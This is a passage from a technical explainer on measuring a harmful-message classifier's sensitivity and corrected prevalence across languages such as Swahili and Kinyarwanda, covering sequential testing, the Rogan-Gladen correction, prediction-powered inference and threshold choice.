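The company may prefer to label 50 harmful messages, test the classifier and label more only if the result is unclear. This saves labels, but each test gives the classifier another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the classifier's true sensitivity is exactly 0.80, so it should fail a test of whether sensitivity is above 0.80. Suppose also that the company tests it after every 50 harmful messages, up to 200, and stops as soon as it passes.

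| Harmful messages so far | Hits needed in an ordinary 5% test | False passes up to this point | Hits needed in a group-sequential plan | False passes up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 4.8% | 48 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 87 | 7.7% | 90 | 0.7% |
| 150 | 129 | 9.1% | 130 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 170 | 10.6% | 171 | 4.0% |

Four ordinary tests give this classifier more than a 10% chance of passing. If the company kept looking forever, the classifier would eventually pass.

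A group-sequential plan fixes the number of looks in advance and makes each one stricter than an ordinary test, so that the total risk stays below 5%. The plan in the table follows a pattern that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed for medical trials in 1979. It is very strict at first, but at the last look it requires only one more hit than an ordinary test. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would pass by the second look about 59% of the time, and the test would then need at least 100 fewer harmful messages.

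Always-valid methods allow the company to check its results after every message. One version works like a bet against the claim that sensitivity is 0.80 or lower. The company starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 for each hit and by 0.5 for each miss, and declares a pass if the score ever reaches 20. If the true sensitivity is 0.80, the average multiplier is 0.80 × 1.125 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance of it ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939.

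The multipliers come from comparing a sensitivity of 0.80 with one of 0.90, and the company has to choose the 0.90 beforehand. Twenty-six hits without a miss would be enough to pass. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.90 needs about 83 harmful messages on average to pass, and one with 0.88 needs about 150. The company's Swahili result, 44 of 50, gives a score of only 2.8.

Stopping because the classifier looks bad, however, does not raise the risk of a false pass, since the company does not declare a pass. If it gives up after 21 hits out of 30, it may abandon an adequate classifier, but it saves labels that it can use after improving the classifier.

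*Don't Pass@k* (2025), a proposal for evaluating language models, recommends adding samples until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance. This rule is safer than stopping when a test passes, but the width still depends on the results. If the target is a Wilson interval less than 20 percentage points wide, 16 hits in 16 samples are enough, whereas 21 hits in 30 samples give an interval 31 points wide.

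Early stopping also makes the measured sensitivity too high. Under the group-sequential plan, a classifier that passes at the first look has flagged at least 48 of 50 messages, so the company will measure at least 0.96 even if the true value is 0.90. The company should report that it stopped early and use an interval designed for sequential data.

For Swahili, the company has already run an ordinary 5% test on its first 50 messages. If it adds 50 more because the result was inconclusive and runs the same test on all 100, it is taking an unplanned second look. The simplest remedy is to set the size or stopping rule for a new sample, collect it and analyse it separately.

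### Correcting reported rates

The company can produce comparable statistics for two languages even when its classifier has different error rates in them, if it corrects for those errors. This matters when the company reports how often users write about self-harm or how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Suppose that 1% of messages are harmful in both English and Kinyarwanda, and that the company counts them with a version of the classifier that raises fewer false alarms than before.

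| | English | Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Harmful messages flagged, as a share of all messages | 0.90% | 0.70% |
| Harmless messages flagged, as a share of all messages | 0.99% | 1.98% |
| Total flagged | 1.9% | 2.7% |

Self-harm appears to be about 40% more common in Kinyarwanda, although the classifier catches fewer of the harmful messages there. With 10,000 messages in each language, this difference would be statistically significant (p = 0.0002) even though it isn't real. For this reason, Arawjo warns researchers never to run significance tests on an LLM judge's raw labels, and demonstrates a similar false finding with a judge that had "substantial agreement" with people.

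The standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, follows from the way the two kinds of flag add up. If π is the true prevalence and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, the share of messages flagged is

flagged = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In Kinyarwanda, this is (0.0268 − 0.02) / 0.68 = 1.0%, the true value. If the company assumes a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.98, it gets 0.0168 / 0.69 = 2.4%, and if it assumes 0.97, it gets a negative number. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less, since using 0.90 instead of 0.70 gives 0.8%. Specificity matters more because most of the flagged messages are false alarms, and specificity determines how many to subtract.

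A few dozen labels can't determine specificity this precisely, just as they couldn't determine the labellers' false positive rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless Kinyarwanda labels, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, almost three times the rate itself. By the same formula, a fixed number of labels would be best split at about 30 harmless messages for every harmful one, but a company needs mostly harmful messages to measure sensitivity.

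*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews of the same scientific paper. GPT-5.4 judged whether the items in each pair were similar, and the researchers used 164 labelled pairs to correct its rates. Among the labelled pairs, it wrongly marked 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones as similar, so its false positive rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. The researchers therefore carried the uncertainty in both error rates into their intervals. That much uncertainty is tolerable when similar pairs are common, but it would make the correction useless for a harm with a prevalence of 1%. The researchers also state that the correction requires error rates to be constant across all the pairs.

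Even this correction doesn't work if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines LLM judges that monitor customer transactions, concludes that a judge's rate of 0% can't put any upper limit on the true rate without human labels.

### Why English error rates can't fill the gap

In the example, using the English error rates for Kinyarwanda would give a prevalence of 1.9%, nearly twice the true value, even though those rates come from many more labels.

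*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that borrowed error rates can be badly misleading, though it compares models rather than languages. On a set of biology questions, the language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. An LLM judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying one set of error rates to both models increased the error, giving a corrected gap of −33.0 points (95% interval −49.3 to −19.4). With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which contains the true gap but is too wide to show which model is more accurate.

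Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with intervals, before sharing anything between models. An interval for the difference that contains zero isn't enough to justify sharing, because with few labels the interval nearly always contains zero. With languages, the company would need some Kinyarwanda labels to check whether it could rely on labels from other languages instead.

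### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a newer way to combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. The company labels a random sample, measures how much the classifier's rate differs from the human rate there, and adjusts the overall rate by that amount:

corrected rate = flagged share of all messages + (harmful share of the sample − flagged share of the sample).

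Suppose people label 1,000 random Kinyarwanda messages and find ten harmful ones. The classifier flags seven of those ten, plus 20 harmless messages. People therefore labelled 1.0% of the sample harmful, while the classifier flagged 2.7%, so the company subtracts 1.7 percentage points from the flagged rate over all its messages.

Plain PPI can be less precise than simply using the human labels, because every false alarm in the sample adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and gives the classifier a weight λ, chosen to make the variance as small as possible:

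corrected rate = harmful share of the sample + λ × (flagged share of all messages − flagged share of the sample).

If the classifier's labels are uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that plain PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The standard errors below use their formulas and assume 1,000 randomly sampled labels and an unlimited number of classified messages.

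| Method | Standard error in English, in points | Standard error in Kinyarwanda, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Plain PPI | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| PPI++ | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Only PPI++ is better than ignoring the classifier. It makes 1,000 English labels as informative as about 1,730, but 1,000 Kinyarwanda labels only as informative as about 1,210. It helps least in the language where the classifier is weakest, which is usually the one with the fewest labels.

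Arawjo's rule of thumb is that such a correction is worthwhile when the squared correlation between the classifier's labels and the human ones is at least 0.4, and that a classifier below 0.2 is too poor to use. At a prevalence of 1%, the squared correlation is 0.42 for the English classifier and 0.18 for the Kinyarwanda one. The Kinyarwanda classifier would reach 0.50 on a sample in which half the messages were harmful, so a company that checked the rule on a balanced test set would overestimate the correlation on live traffic. Arawjo's software does not calculate any statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. At 1% prevalence, even a random sample of 50 messages contains no harmful ones about 60% of the time.

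Other results also show that a classifier adds little when harm is rare. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. For a judge with sensitivity and specificity both 0.95, it holds only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. They also tried seven current judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none reached that standard. GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

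Unlike Rogan-Gladen, PPI needs a labelled sample with the same prevalence as the traffic, or weights that restore it. If the company used a balanced set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless Kinyarwanda messages without weights, the classifier would miss 15 of the harmful ones and flag one harmless one. PPI would then add 14 percentage points and report a prevalence of almost 17%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 1.0% on average, because it uses only sensitivity and specificity from the labelled set. Lee and colleagues prefer it because labelled sets often have a different mix from the data of interest.

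Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adapt the Rogan-Gladen idea to test whether a chatbot's failure rate is below a limit. They convert that limit into a maximum share of responses the classifier may flag, then lower the maximum to allow for uncertainty about the classifier's error rates. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the Kinyarwanda classifier grades 10,000 responses. If the company knew the classifier's error rates exactly, the chatbot would pass with up to 5.0% of its responses flagged, or a true failure rate of 4.5%. If the company estimated the error rates from 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, the chatbot would pass only if fewer than 2.2% were flagged. False alarms alone account for 2.0%, so only a chatbot with a true failure rate below about 0.4% would normally pass. The test rarely certifies an unsafe chatbot, but with so few labels it also rejects nearly every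 safe one.

### Deciding without a comparability claim

To protect Kinyarwanda speakers now, the company can set a separate, lower threshold for their language, and even 30 harmful messages can help it choose one. Suppose the 30 are a random sample of harmful messages. If the company lowers the threshold until the classifier flags all of them, the probability that true sensitivity is at least 0.90 is 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰), whatever the distribution of scores. If it stops at 27 of 30 to match the 90% in English, the probability is only 35%, because the threshold fits these messages better than new ones.

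The new threshold causes more false alarms, perhaps many more if one harmful message has a very low score. The company can estimate the false positive rate without labels. Nearly all live messages are harmless, so the share that the new threshold flags is close to that rate.

The 96% no longer holds if the company also tries several models or policy wordings on the 30 messages, so it should then test the threshold on new messages. Twenty new harmful messages would be enough to expose a serious mistake.

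Human review is a better choice if a lower threshold would cause too many unnecessary interventions. In the earlier example with 20,000 Swahili messages, the band of scores just below the threshold held 1,500 messages, about 30 of them harmful. At 30 seconds each, a reviewer could read them all in 12.5 hours and raise the estimated number of harmful messages caught from 250 to 280. The reviewer would also produce labels for the next validation. But reviewing only this band would miss harmful messages with very low scores, so the company should also review a small random sample of the rest.

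In its safety report, the company should describe comparability as "not established" for both languages and give the counts, 44 of 50 in Swahili and 21 of 30 in Kinyarwanda. Fiedler similarly advises weakening claims based on corrected estimates when the diagnostics look bad, instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable answer.

A company can reasonably deploy a classifier whose performance isn't yet established if it is likely to be better than the alternative. If the alternative in Swahili is a keyword list that catches 60% of harmful messages and raises as many false alarms as the classifier, then catching 44 of 50 harmful messages is strong evidence that the classifier is better, because the interval for its catch rate starts at 76%. In Kinyarwanda the interval starts at 52%, so the company can't yet be sure that the classifier beats even a list of that quality. It would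 be safer there to run both and have a person who reads Kinyarwanda check the messages that only one of them flags.
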